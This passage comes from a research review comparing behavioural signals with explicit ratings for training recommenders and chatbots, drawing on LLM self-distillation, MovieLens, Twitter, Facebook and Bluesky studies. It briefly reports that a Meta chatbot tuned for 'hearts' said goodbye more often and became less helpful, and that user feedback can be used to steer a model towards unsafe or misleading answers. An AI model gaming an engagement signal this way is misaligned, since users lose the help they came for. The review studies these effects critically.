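It is less clear that the users' dissatisfaction was responsible. When Wang and colleagues hid the complaints and the request for improvement from the smaller model, its WildBench score was still 51.0. DRIFT also worked on UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 had scored the answers and no user had complained. The larger model reached 59.3 with that data, slightly more than with real complaints. The rejected answers in the user data came from ChatGPT, often from older versions, so a newer model might gain from learning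 to prefer its own answers to almost any of them. Replacing the rejected answers with random ones from the same logs would test this.

### Comparing probabilities before and after the follow-up

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, need neither a label for the follow-up nor a second answer. Their method, a form of *self-distillation*, relies on the fact that a model can often tell what it should have written once it has seen the user's reaction. It works as follows:

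1. The model answers a request, and the user sends another message.
2. The same model receives the request again, together with that message and an instruction to use it as guidance.
3. Without writing a new answer, the model calculates how likely it would now be to produce each token of its original answer.
4. Training makes tokens that became more likely more probable in future, and tokens that became less likely less probable.

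The signal for each token is

A = log(probability with the follow-up / probability without it)

In one example, a user asks, "Answer with YES or NO: Is water wet?" The model replies that YES, water is wet, and the user objects that she had asked for only YES or NO. The probabilities below are invented to show the calculation.

| Token | Without the follow-up | With the follow-up | A |
|---|---|---|---|
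| YES | 0.90 | 0.95 | +0.05 |
| , | 0.60 | 0.03 | −3.00 |
| water | 0.90 | 0.80 | −0.12 |
| is | 0.98 | 0.97 | −0.01 |
| wet | 0.95 | 0.93 | −0.02 |

Nearly all of the penalty falls on the comma, because the model should have stopped before it. After the comma, the remaining words are likely whether or not the complaint is in the model's input. Training therefore barely changes the probability of "YES" but makes the model less likely to add a comma after it, even when nobody has complained. A thumbs-down would have penalised the whole answer, including the correct part.

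The method also handles changes of subject. If the user replies to a draft email by asking for 27 × 4, her question hardly changes the probabilities of the words in the email, so the model learns almost nothing from it. The model can't learn when the user doesn't reply, since there is no message to learn from.

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, under idealised assumptions, the method maximises the user's satisfaction. One assumption is that the model uses Bayes' rule to infer from the follow-up which answer came before it. In the example, this would have the opposite effect, because the complaint is most likely after a wordy answer and so should make the wordy answer *more* probable. In practice, the method seems to work because the instruction presents the message as guidance for a new answer. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence for the method than the proof is.

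Kleine Buening and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 14,000 conversations from WildFeedback, which consists of about 3% of WildChat's conversations, chosen because they seem to contain feedback. The model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 49.3% to 51.9%, its IFEval score from 83.9% to 85.0%, and its score on a set of hard prompts from 14.0% to 15.5%. Training on the same number of random WildChat conversations raised the first two scores to 50.7% and 84.5% but lowered the third to 13.4%. The researchers give no margins of error, and the smaller changes could be due to chance.

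Li and colleagues used simulated users to compare a version of the method with their own. That version raised Qwen3-8B's average score from 49.2 to 49.6 and lowered another model's from 49.8 to 48.7. Their own method raised both models' scores by at least three points.

The most impressive results on adapting to one person also come from simulated users. After 200 interactions with a simulated user who liked short, casual answers, the trained model beat the original more than 95% of the time. But the simulator had instructions to comment only on whether the answer matched these preferences. Real users are much less consistent. Li and colleagues found that simulated users gave specific feedback that a model could act on in 97% of tasks, compared with 50% for real users.

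Learning from each user's reactions also makes it easier for people to deliberately steer a model. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish an honest correction from an attempt to make the model unsafe, and that follow-ups may reward answers that are misleading or break the model's rules.

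## Explicit ratings and how they compare with behaviour

Instead of guessing what a follow-up message means, a developer can ask the user for a rating. Earlier sections used ratings to check behavioural signals, for example when workers chose between two chatbot answers while a website recorded their mouse movements. But ratings have errors too. Few people give them, those who do may rate unusual items, and someone who gives a film four stars this month may give it three the next.

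### How many people rate, and what they rate

Chang and colleagues cite an estimate that only 1–3% of chatbot users rate answers, but it has a weak basis. They took it from the DRIFT paper by Wang and colleagues, which cites a May 2024 blog post by Tuomas Lounamaa on the website of Nebuly, a company that sells analytics for AI products. Neither paper adds data. On another company's blog, Miguelañez's *Feedback Collection UX* gives the same range as a share of interactions, which is a very different claim. If people rate 2% of the answers they see, and every answer is equally likely to get a rating, 64% of those who see 50 answers will rate at least one.

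Two companies have published figures from their own logs. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in another paper titled *Reading Between the Lines*, studied a coding assistant that Google's developers use at work. Over nine weeks, 372 developers had about 6,300 conversations with it. They pressed thumbs-up or thumbs-down in 2% of the conversations and on 0.6% of the messages. That is about 120 conversations, so at most about a third of the developers rated anything, and possibly far fewer.

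Users of Meta AI, a general chatbot, can press and hold an answer to add a heart. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* that about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages received one. They call hearts implicit feedback, but this report counts them as explicit ratings because a heart is a judgement that the user volunteers.

Ratings, like clicks, are more likely in some conversations than others. Hearts were concentrated in emotional conversations, recommendations and personal writing, and people often used them to end a chat warmly. Messages containing the word "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive one. Comparing chatbots by their number of hearts would therefore favour one that often says goodbye over one that does practical tasks such as fixing spreadsheets.

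Less is known about who the raters are. For *Constraining Participation*, Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024) surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in 2023, and found that 78% were under 35 and 63% were men. But they recruited partly through AI forums and looked for people who had sent feedback, so the survey can't show how raters differ from other users.

### How consistent ratings are

In *I Like It... I Like It Not*, Amatriain, Pujol and Oliver (2009) asked people to rate the same films on three occasions. The *root-mean-square error* between occasions ranged from 0.557 to 0.816 stars on a five-star scale, depending on the comparison. This measure is the square root of the average squared difference between ratings.

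Suppose each rating is a person's stable opinion plus a random error with standard deviation σ. Two ratings of the same film then differ by √2 · σ, because both contain an error, so

σ = 0.557 / √2 ≈ 0.39 at the low end

σ = 0.816 / √2 ≈ 0.58 at the high end

Even a recommender with exact data on everyone's stable opinion would mispredict their next rating by about this much. *Estimating the Magic Barrier of Recommender Systems*, which measured the same kind of inconsistency on a commercial film site, calls this limit the "magic barrier". Some of the disagreement may come from users really changing their minds, in which case σ overstates the error.

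In a second paper from 2009, *Rate it again*, Amatriain, Pujol and colleagues used repeated ratings of the same items to remove some of the noise, which made recommendations more accurate. This works only if the errors are random, because averaging can't remove an error that pushes every rating in the same direction.

A predicted rating on the screen can cause such an error. In *Is Seeing Believing?* (2003), Cosley and colleagues had users of the film site MovieLens re-rate films, and showed some of them predictions deliberately set too high or too low. The new ratings tended to move towards the prediction, whether or not it was accurate. People who had half forgotten a film may have used the prediction as a reminder, which would be sensible if they trusted the site. But a recommender that shows its predictions and then trains on the resulting ratings will seem more accurate than it is, because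 its errors have influenced those ratings.

### How the form affects the answer

The buttons and labels around a rating also matter. Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) studied them in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, a collaboration between academic researchers and the online marketplace eBay. They inspected 40 products with generative AI features, had 24 eBay employees evaluate a selection of feedback tools, and then interviewed 13 eBay users as they tried a prototype.

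Eight of the 40 products had no way to give feedback. The others almost always asked for negative feedback but asked for positive feedback less often or in less detail. Some products accepted both kinds on their website but only complaints in their mobile app. Mobile users would therefore seem less satisfied than website users in a comparison of their ratings, even if they liked the product just as much.

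In the interviews, every participant noticed thumbs placed below an answer, but some missed thumbs placed on top of an image. The researchers also asked participants to imagine various problems. Those with a serious one, such as harmful content, sometimes ignored the thumbs and looked for a way to report it, because they thought of the thumbs as a vote on whether the answer was helpful. A company that counts only thumbs could miss some of its most important complaints.

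Participants also disagreed about whether the thumbs referred to the latest answer or to the whole feature. When an answer contained both text and recommended products, a thumbs-down could refer to either. Training on it as a judgement of the text would be a mistake if the user disliked only the products.

After a thumbs-down, the prototype offered a list of possible reasons. Participants could pick several, but most either thought they could pick only one or were unsure. Some weren't sure what "stereotyping or bias" would mean on eBay, and those who chose it also chose "offensive or inappropriate". Many existing forms had few or no options for such problems. If a form doesn't mention bias, the company can learn little from a low number of reports about bias.

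Frik and colleagues did not measure how many people would respond to each design outside the interviews. The participants were between 36 and 70 years old, received $50 each, and were imagining problems to test the tool. The study is good evidence that people misunderstand these forms, but not of how often. It also suggests that hearts on Meta AI are so rare partly because feedback options that require a long press are harder to find.

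People who give a rating know that they are giving feedback, but they may not know what they are sending, so they can still be unaware users in the sense that matters for training. Only two of the 13 participants mentioned that information they had not entered, such as their location or purchase history, might be sent with their feedback. Most of the existing tools did not explain whether feedback would train a model or who would see it. Some showed a privacy notice only after the user's vote had gone through.

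### A field experiment on MovieLens

Film recommendation is the best place to compare ratings with behaviour, because users of film sites produce plenty of both. Early research on recommenders relied heavily on explicit ratings (Jannach, Lerche and Zanker, 2018). In 2012, Amatriain and Basilico of Netflix objected that a ranking based only on predicted ratings can leave out films that people would want to watch but wouldn't rate highly.

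Zhao, Harper and colleagues (2018), in *Explicit or Implicit Feedback?*, tested the difference on MovieLens in 2017. They invited visitors to try a new recommender and randomly assigned those who accepted to one of six. The analysis covers the first month of 1,508 users, about 250 for each recommender:

- The *ratings* model predicted how many stars a user would give each film.
- The *actions* model predicted whether she would respond positively to a film on her screen by opening its page, adding it to her wishlist or giving it at least four stars.
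- The *two-factor blend* combined these two predictions and adjusted their weights as people used it, to get more positive actions.
- The *four-factor blend* added each film's release year and popularity.
- The *history blend* also considered what the site had already recommended to the user.
- The *return* model used the same information as the history blend, but learned from past records of whether users came back within a week.

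The first two models matched users with films in much the same way as Hu and colleagues' model matched households with television shows. They trained on a year of records, with 52 million film displays, 2 million positive actions and 2.1 million ratings.

The results below include how often a view of the front page led to a positive or a negative action. A negative action was a rating of 3.5 stars or lower or a click on "not interested". "Browsing pages" are the longer lists that users could open from the front page.

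| Recommender | Front-page views per user | Browsing pages per user | Positive action | Negative action | Average satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 9.6 | 41.8 | 7.4% | 2.0% | 2.89 |
| Actions | 13.1 | 72.6 | 14.7% | 5.2% | 3.03 |
| Two-factor blend | 14.1 | 48.4 | 13.3% | 4.9% | 3.00 |
| Four-factor blend | 13.9 | 63.8 | 12.5% | 4.7% | 2.78 |
| History blend | 9.6 | 41.4 | 14.0% | 6.1% | 3.17 |
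| Return | 10.5 | 35.2 | 10.1% | 4.1% | 2.62 |

Compared with the ratings model, the actions model led people to open 74% more browsing pages and doubled the rate of positive actions on the front page. It also multiplied the rate of negative actions by more than two and a half. The differences in satisfaction were not statistically significant, and neither were the differences in the number of visits, even for the return model, which was meant to bring people back.

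Zhao and colleagues conclude that training on actions increases engagement but is less precise, and they warn that it could reduce satisfaction. The conclusion is well supported, but the warning is less so. More than half of the ratings people gave during the experiment counted as negative, including ratings of 3.5 out of 5, which are hardly rejections. The actions model may also have shown people more films they had already seen and could rate, which would increase both positive and negative actions.

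Their other reason for concern is that people who opened more browsing pages tended to be less satisfied. But this is a correlation between users, and dissatisfaction may cause browsing, since someone who can't find anything to watch will keep looking. The actions model greatly increased browsing, and its users were, if anything, slightly more satisfied than those of the ratings model.

The survey was also too small to rule out a meaningful effect, with about 60 responses per question for each recommender. If individual answers had a standard deviation of one point, the margin of error for a difference between two recommenders would be about 0.36 points, more than twice the gap between the ratings and actions models. Respondents may not have been typical, since so few people responded to a banner that the researchers replaced it with a pop-up.

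The experiment also didn't cleanly compare explicit with implicit feedback, because the actions model counted high ratings as positive actions. A more important difference between the models may be that the ratings model learned only from films that people had rated. It could learn how many stars someone would give a film, but had no examples of films that people were shown and ignored. The actions model had such examples, so it was better suited to choosing films that people would respond to.

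Noise in the ratings was probably a smaller handicap. The ratings model's root-mean-square error on new ratings was 0.957 stars. If MovieLens users were as inconsistent as the people in Amatriain and colleagues' study, their inconsistency would account for 17% to 36% of the squared error.

Chang and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence that asking for ratings too often makes people less satisfied. The experiment did not test this, because the researchers did not vary how often they asked.

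The participants had agreed to try a new recommender but did not know the details of the experiment. People commonly rate films on MovieLens to get better recommendations, so the participants probably knew that their ratings trained the system, but they may not have realised that opening a film's page did too.

### Ratings of AI answers and later behaviour

People's ratings of a chatbot can differ from how they reacted during the same conversation. In Amazon's 2017 Alexa Prize, people talked to competing chatbots through a smart speaker and then rated, from 1 to 5, how much they would like to talk to the same bot again. *Data-Efficient Methods for Dialogue Systems (2020)* found no correlation between these ratings and the praise or complaints people had voiced during the conversation. Longer conversations contained more praise, but they also gave people more opportunities to praise the bot.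 The ratings may have measured something different from the praise and complaints, since a person can enjoy a conversation without wanting another.

In Google's logs, the two kinds of signal agreed better. Nam and colleagues used a language model to classify the tone of each follow-up message as positive, negative or neutral. About 8% of messages were positive or negative, more than 13 times as many as had a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Only 32 messages had both a thumbs rating and a positive or negative tone, but in these the two were significantly associated, with a correlation of about 0.5.

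The 8% figure is probably too low. When two of the researchers checked a sample, they disagreed with a quarter of the "neutral" labels. If that sample was typical, the method missed more positive and negative messages than it found. People who give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down and then comment in their next message may be unusually expressive, so the agreement might not hold for others.

Nam and colleagues also compared the tone of developers' messages over four weeks with whether those developers used the assistant at all in the next four. The correlation was 0.15, so tone accounts for only about 2% of the variation in who returned. The correlation may be weak partly because returning is an imperfect sign of satisfaction. People at work can keep using a tool that frustrates them if the alternatives are worse, and stop using one they like when a project ends. The researchers did not test whether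 thumbs ratings predicted return any better.

Meta's data allow that comparison for ratings. Han and colleagues looked at how people rated answers on their first day with Meta AI and whether they were still active in the second week, accounting for how much they had used it on the first day. For each increase of ten percentage points in the share of answers with a given rating, the odds of staying changed as follows:

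| First-day rating | Change in the odds of staying |
|---|---|
| Heart | +8% |
| Thumbs-up | +5% |
| Thumbs-down | −7% |

All three associations are statistically significant but small. If half of new users normally stay, an 8% increase in the odds raises the share to 51.9%. A ten-point increase in hearts is very large when only one message in a thousand gets one. The ratings may also not be the reason users return, since people who like chatbots may both give hearts and come back.

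Meta chose hearts as a training signal partly because of this link with retention. Han and colleagues trained a reward model to predict hearts. Across ten versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score correlated at 0.95 with the rate at which users gave hearts. They then used the reward model, along with rewards for helpfulness and safety, to train new versions. In a live test, the version with the most emphasis on hearts received 28% more of them, or about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 messages. Its helpfulness score fell by 16%, and it said "bye" in 2.8% of its messages, up from 0.7%.

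The reward model therefore predicted hearts very well, but this doesn't show that hearts measure how useful an answer was. Han and colleagues don't report whether more people stayed with the new version. Neither they nor Nam and colleagues recorded whether users had finished what they set out to do, which would test both ratings and behaviour better than retention does.

### What each signal measures better

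The comparison below groups many different signals together. Its last two rows rest more on reasoning than on direct tests.

| | Explicit ratings | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Poor: 0.6% of messages at Google, and 0.1% at Meta for hearts | Much better, though many records are hard to interpret |
| Negative information | Clear when people give it, but the reason is often missing | Often ambiguous, because people may ignore things they would have liked; complaints in follow-up messages are clearer |
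| Sensitivity to the interface | High: predictions on the screen, the placement of buttons and the list of reasons all matter | High: position, scrolling and automatic playback all matter |
| Openness to deliberate distortion | High, because a false rating takes one click | High for clicks, lower for actions with a real cost, such as a purchase |
| Closeness to reflective preference | Usually closer, because people give a judgement after seeing the item | Weak for impulsive clicks, stronger for considered choices such as keeping or correcting a draft |

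## Measured gaps between what people do and what they endorse

Explicit ratings are usually closer than clicks to what people endorse on reflection, but that matters only if ratings and clicks often disagree. Social media is a good place to check, because researchers can ask people about the posts in their own feeds and compare the answers with the engagement-based ranking.

### Twitter's ranking and its users' answers

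In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) studied 806 Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension copied the first ten tweets from each user's personalised feed, covering the page so the user could not read them yet. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from the accounts the user followed. They then showed the user all of these tweets in random order and asked whether she wanted to see tweets like each one on Twitter, which emotions its author was expressing and how it made her feel.

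The chronological feed of newest tweets serves as a baseline because users choose whom to follow. If the anger in the ranked feed came only from the accounts people follow, the chronological feed would be equally angry. The table gives the difference between the ranked and chronological feeds in standard deviations.

| Users' answers | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
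| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Wanting to see tweets like it | +0.06 | −0.18 |

If the ratings followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 would make the average tweet in the ranked feed angrier than about 68% of those in the chronological feed. The ranked feed also contained more hostility towards people on the other political side (+0.24), and its tweets left readers with a lower opinion of that side (−0.17).

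Overall, users still wanted the ranked tweets slightly more than the chronological ones. Answers were scored −1 for "no", 0 for "indifferent" and 1 for "yes", so their standard deviation can't be more than 1. The overall advantage is therefore equivalent to at most six answers in 100 moving up one step, and the disadvantage for political tweets to at most 18 in 100 moving down one step. Since users wanted the ranked political tweets less than the chronological ones, they probably preferred the ranked tweets on other subjects.

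Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the site with the ranked feed. The ranking is clearly better by that measure, but based on users' answers it is barely better overall and worse for politics.

Milli and colleagues measured a gap between users' answers and Twitter's ranking. They did not record what each participant clicked, so they could not compare a person's answers with that person's own behaviour. A tweet may have ranked highly because other people argued about it. The ranking drew on behaviour from ordinary use before the study, when users had no reason to try to impress a researcher, while the answers came from paid participants who knew that researchers would read them.

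### Feeds built from what people say they want

Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed from users' answers, keeping the ten tweets each user most wanted out of about twenty. These tweets were less angry and less partisan than those in Twitter's ranked feed, and they made readers happier.

Feeds that gave people what they asked for may also have been more one-sided. Nearly all of the drop in partisan tweets came from showing fewer tweets by the reader's political opponents. Hostility fell because readers saw fewer attacks on their own side, while attacks on their opponents remained about as common. Such a feed could therefore be more pleasant but also more agreeable to people's existing views.

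Twenty tweets are a small pool, and Twitter had selected about half of them for engagement. Users might have welcomed polite tweets from the other side if there had been more of them. Many tweets had tied scores, and when the researchers broke the ties in favour of less hostile tweets instead of at random, hostility fell sharply and the feed did not become more one-sided.

Asking people about every tweet is impractical, so *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) tests feeds built from interviews about what people want. Participants preferred the interview-based feed to a baseline feed 48% of the time, preferred the baseline 29% of the time and had no preference the rest of the time. When participants instead set out their wishes through a structured manual process, they preferred the resulting feed 33% of the time and the baseline 28%, which is not a significant difference. People seem to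 need help turning what they want into instructions, and even with an interview, they often judged the result no better than the baseline.

### Bias in Facebook's feed and friend suggestions

Impulse may be one reason for such gaps. In the Facebook audits mentioned in the opening section, the main News Feed favoured posts by people's own group, while friend suggestions showed no such bias. Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023) had predicted this in *Automating Automaticity*, expecting an algorithm trained on quick reactions to be more biased than one trained on deliberate choices. In a survey of 300 people, users said they thought more carefully about adding a suggested friend than about reacting to a post.

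In the United States, 662 users shared their screens on a video call while an assistant recorded the first 60 posts in their News Feed and each poster's apparent race. Users rated how much they wanted to see each post, from 1 to 7. Among posts with the same rating, those by people of the user's own race appeared 1.19 places higher. In India, where 200 users took part and the groups were Hindus and Muslims, the difference was 1.11 places. Both differences are small in a list of 60 posts but statistically significant.

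In friend suggestions, the researchers could rule out an own-group advantage of more than about 0.19 places for the 436 American users in this half of the audit. The Indian sample was smaller, and they could not rule out an advantage of up to 0.84 places there.

Users rated posts by how much they wanted to see them but friend suggestions by how familiar each person was, which weakens the comparison between the two algorithms. Agan and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithms also differ in ways unrelated to how carefully people choose.

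For 104 of the American users, the researchers also recorded the last ten posts that each had reacted to or commented on. This allows a more direct comparison of behaviour with stated preference:

| Posts | Share by people of the user's own race |
|---|---|
| The ten the user most wanted to see | 44.7% |
| The first ten in the News Feed | 50.5% |
| The last ten the user reacted to or commented on | 59.9% |

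The gap between the first and last rows is about 15 percentage points. Some of it must come from Facebook's ranking, because users can react only to posts they have seen. The friend who posted can also see any reaction or comment, so people may respond out of courtesy to those they know best. In that case, people would be adjusting their behaviour for an audience as well as their stated preferences.

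In a laboratory experiment, researchers varied only time pressure. They asked 981 people to choose four films from recommendations, each labelled with an invented name that suggested the recommender's race and gender. People in a hurry chose films recommended by their own group 3.1 percentage points more often than other films. With more time, the difference was 1.4 points.

A second experiment, with 753 white men, did not reproduce this result. The differences were 0.5 points when participants chose in a hurry and 0.8 points when they had more time, and neither was statistically significant. Even so, an algorithm trained on the rushed choices favoured the user's own group by 3.3 places, compared with 1.9 for one trained on the unhurried choices. Agan and colleagues explain that an algorithm averages over many similar choices, so it can pick up a bias too faint to detect in the choices themselves.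 It can also pick up chance patterns. The evidence that Facebook's feed favours people's own group is therefore stronger than the evidence that haste is the reason.

Ranking posts by users' stated preferences would have shown people more posts from other racial groups on Facebook, but fewer tweets from the other political side on Twitter. Milli and colleagues suggest that favouring one's political side may be partly a considered preference, and not just a reflex.

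### How young adults explain their own gap

In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) asked Americans aged 18 to 24 why their behaviour differed from what they said they wanted. Participants first had one minute to scroll through a mock feed of eight real Facebook posts and react instinctively. They then saw eight different posts of the same kinds and divided ten coins among them to show how much similar content they wanted in an ideal feed.

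The researchers counted a gap when someone engaged with low-quality news, such as a conspiracy theory, after giving that kind of content no more than one coin. Of 38 people, 34 had a gap. The researchers excluded the other four from the interviews by design, and the final sample was 20 people. As a group, these 20 gave significantly more coins to high-quality sources but did not engage with them more.

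The sample is small and was selected for having a gap, so it can't show how common gaps are among young adults. The method also makes gaps easy to find, because it compares a hurried reaction with a description of an ideal. Giving a post a single coin is only a weak rejection, since an even split of ten coins among eight posts would give each 1.25.

Participants mostly blamed the platforms. They said controversial posts attract more engagement, companies profit from that engagement, and very active users have too much influence on what everyone sees. One had liked a conspiracy post once and then received many similar ones. Another complained, "The platform pushes popular stuff that isn't necessarily what I want." The participants most satisfied with their feeds tended to feel in control of them.

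These explanations may be right about ordinary feeds, but they don't explain the gap the researchers measured. The mock feed had no algorithm that learned from participants, but participants still engaged with posts they had little wish to see in an ideal feed. People can notice that their behaviour and wishes differ without knowing why.

In the interviews, each participant chose one of three imaginary people, such as a young conservative or a liberal activist, and arranged up to 15 posts into an ideal feed for that person. Kim and colleagues hoped this would reduce the pressure to give socially acceptable answers. These feeds gave trustworthy sources more prominence than a ranking by the posts' original engagement did. They were also about as politically mixed as that ranking, unlike the feeds Milli and colleagues simulated from users' answers.

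However, what people think others should see may differ from what they want to see themselves. A person may think that a young conservative should read opposing views but have little interest in reading them herself. Four participants produced feeds that resembled the engagement ranking. Two did so on purpose, by imagining they were a company trying to hold people's attention. The other two wanted a trustworthy feed but did not know which news outlets were reliable, so a developer may not be able to tell from even a sincere stated preference which posts would satisfy it.

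### Field experiments that measure engagement and satisfaction

The audits compared posts, but people may feel differently about a feed after using it for weeks. Several recent experiments changed people's feeds and measured both their use and their experience of the platform.

William Brady and colleagues recruited 2,000 users of Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders build feeds, for an eight-week experiment around the 2024 US presidential election. They randomly assigned each user to one of three feeds (Northwestern University, *Researchers found that 'diversifying' social feeds cut exposure to toxic content*, 2026). One ranked posts by predicted engagement, one showed the newest posts first, and one reduced the influence of extreme and very active users.

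After the election, people with the third feed said they enjoyed Bluesky more than people with the engagement feed did. The engagement feed did not significantly change how much people posted, liked or shared. The enjoyment result compares only two feeds after an election, on a platform whose users lean left, so it may not hold elsewhere.

The experiment also suggests that some gaps arise because a feed's ranking reflects other people's behaviour. According to Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026), hardly anyone in the study engaged with toxic posts or with the moral and emotional posts that the engagement feed promoted. A small number of very active users produced most of the reactions to extreme content. If so, a feed can fill up with posts that most of its users neither want nor react to, even if those users are not impulsive or inconsistent.

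Counting likes and replies may miss other kinds of engagement, though. An earlier experiment, described on ProMarket, used a browser extension to hide toxic posts at random from 742 users of Facebook, X and YouTube for six weeks in 2022. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) cites it as causal evidence that toxic content increases engagement. Both findings could be true if toxic posts keep people reading without prompting them to respond.

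Stray and colleagues ran a much larger experiment, with 9,386 people over six months. Their browser extension changed what people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X, using one of five rankings meant to reduce political hostility or inform people better. Participants had agreed to the tracking but did not know which ranking they had. Averaged over the five rankings, participants' active time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 minutes on X.

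People's reported experience of social media worsened by 0.038 standard deviations. Most of this drop came from two rankings, one that added news from reliable outlets and one that replaced political posts with posts challenging stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans. Those rankings may have removed posts from accounts that people had chosen to follow. The effects are small, and the extension worked only on desktop computers, but the results show that replacing an engagement ranking does not automatically give people what they prefer, because researchers, like platforms, can differ from users on what makes a good feed.

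In a third experiment, *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) paid 4,965 X users to use either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic one increased engagement by 0.14 standard deviations but had no significant effect on wellbeing. General wellbeing depends on far more than a social media feed, so people may still have enjoyed X more or less than before.

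Before the experiment, 76% of participants were using the algorithmic feed. This may not reveal a strong preference, because that feed was the default and people often keep whatever they start with, as Beshears and colleagues found in their study of retirement savings plans.

Gauthier and colleagues also found that the algorithmic feed made people more likely to follow conservative accounts (11.7%, against 8.0% with the chronological feed), and that people kept following the political activists they had found through it even after switching the algorithm off. This complicates the Twitter audit, which treated the accounts people follow as their deliberate choice. Earlier rankings may have shaped part of the chronological baseline, in which case the audit understates the algorithm's total effect.

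### Limits on screen time and films that wait

All of these studies rely on what people say. Other studies have found conflicts between two things that the same person does. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2022) gave people a way to limit their future screen time. Someone who expects to use her phone exactly as much as she now thinks best has no reason to set a limit. If she sets one and it reduces her use, her choice conflicts with what she would otherwise have done later, as with the person in the opening section who plans a task and then drops it.

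The experiment took place in 2020 with about 2,000 American adults and covered six platforms, according to a later policy brief by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song. The limits reduced use substantially. The researchers also paid people for a while to use social media less, and their use stayed lower after the payments ended, which suggests that some of their earlier use had been habit. Technology Decisions' *Digital addiction is real* adds that participants reported losing less sleep and using their phones less to procrastinate.

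From these results, Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. This estimate depends on the assumptions of their economic model as well as on the data. Self-control problems don't explain the other 69% of use, so a platform would be wrong more often if it treated all time as unwanted than if it treated all of it as wanted.

Film rentals show a similar conflict. *Highbrow Films Gather Dust* (Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman, 2009) examined four months of records from an online DVD rental service. It distinguished films that people feel they *should* watch, such as documentaries, from films they *want* to watch, such as action films. The same customer kept "should" films significantly longer than "want" films. Customers were also more likely to return two films in reverse order if they had rented the "should" film first.

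A recommender trained on a customer's rentals would predict that she likes documentaries, while one trained on how quickly she returns films would predict that she prefers action. Both use implicit feedback from the same person, who had no particular reason to expect researchers to study either choice. A long delay before returning a film suggests that choices for later and choices for tonight reflect different wishes. It is not a certain sign of reluctance, though, because a demanding film may need a free evening.

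### Whether stated preferences are only for show

The simplest objection to much of this evidence is that people are less honest in their answers than in their behaviour. Most people would like to seem well informed, fair and civil, and a survey lets them do so without any effort. If someone says she wants science news and then reads gossip every evening, perhaps she just wants gossip. On this view, engagement rankings serve people's real preferences, and the apparent gap is between those preferences and the ones they like to display.

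The objection is strongest against Kim and colleagues' interviews. Asking for an ideal feed invites people to describe their ideals, and participants knew a researcher was listening. Using imaginary people may have made participants less embarrassed about their own habits, but it also made it easy to recommend reliable news that they would not have to read. If it were the only evidence, the common complaint of spending too much time on social media could also be seen as partly for show.

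The desire to make a good impression is a weaker explanation of the Twitter results. People who wanted to look civil should have rejected attacks on their opponents, yet the feed built from their answers kept those attacks and mainly removed attacks on their own side. People also admitted to wanting the engagement-ranked tweets slightly more overall. Some may have played down their interest in angry political tweets, which could account for part of the gap between what they did and what they endorsed, but their answers as a whole do not look like an attempt to make a good impression.

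Participants in the Facebook audits may have hidden a preference for their own race. Agan and colleagues reply that participants did not know the study was about race. When asked to guess its purpose, none of 50 participants mentioned race or bias. To hide a preference, participants would also have had to keep a rough count of their ratings for each group across dozens of posts. This reply is fairly convincing. Agan and colleagues also argue that the same dishonesty should have produced an apparent bias in friend suggestions, but this argument is weaker because people rated those only for familiarity.

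The film experiment with time pressure can't show whether people's hurried or slow choices are more sincere. Extra time may let people act on their considered preferences, but it may also let them notice how a choice will look and correct it. An observer would see the same change in both cases, so the question would remain open even if the first experiment's result had held up in the second.

The wish to look good explains the screen-time limits and the DVD rentals least well, because that evidence doesn't depend on survey answers. A person who restricts her own phone gives something up, and a customer who rents a documentary uses part of her subscription on it. Some participants in Allcott and colleagues' experiment may have set limits to please the researchers, but they would have had to give up some phone use to do so.

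Those who trust behaviour as evidence of preference can still argue that the later choice is better informed. The customer may have overestimated how much she would enjoy the documentary, and left it on the shelf once she knew her mood. We can't tell from the rental records whether she misjudged her enjoyment or lacked self-control, but asking her after she had watched both films would help. If she was usually glad to have seen the documentary, her delay was a poor guide to what she wanted, whereas if she was usually bored, her decision to rent it was the poor guide.

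## Separating impulse from considered preference

A company that wants its users to be glad they visited must decide which of their clicks and how much of their time on the site to count as evidence of what they want. Kleinberg and colleagues built a mathematical model of how such a company can get this wrong. Other researchers have proposed ways to infer people's considered preferences from their behaviour, all of which depend on an assumption about which behaviour reflects those preferences.

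### How engagement can rise while welfare falls

The model describes someone going through a feed one item at a time. Her thoughtful side decides whether to open the app and weighs each item against other uses of her time. Her impulsive side reacts only to the item on the screen. Four quantities determine how a visit goes:

- v is the average value of an item to her thoughtful side while she still wants more.
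- W is the value of what she would otherwise do in the time one item takes.
- q is the chance, after each item, that she still wants more.
- p is the chance that impulse carries her on to the next item, whether or not she wants it.

On average, she wants 1/(1 − q) items per visit, and each is worth v − W to her. Once she has had enough, further items are worth nothing and each costs her W. Impulse still keeps her there for an average of p/(1 − p) more items. It makes no difference before that point, because she would have continued anyway. This gives

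average session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

average net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the net value is negative, she does not open the app at all. The table shows some examples with W = 1.

| Content | v | q | p | Wanted items | Unwanted items | Session length | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1.5 | 0.90 | 0.5 | 10 | 1 | 11 | 4 |
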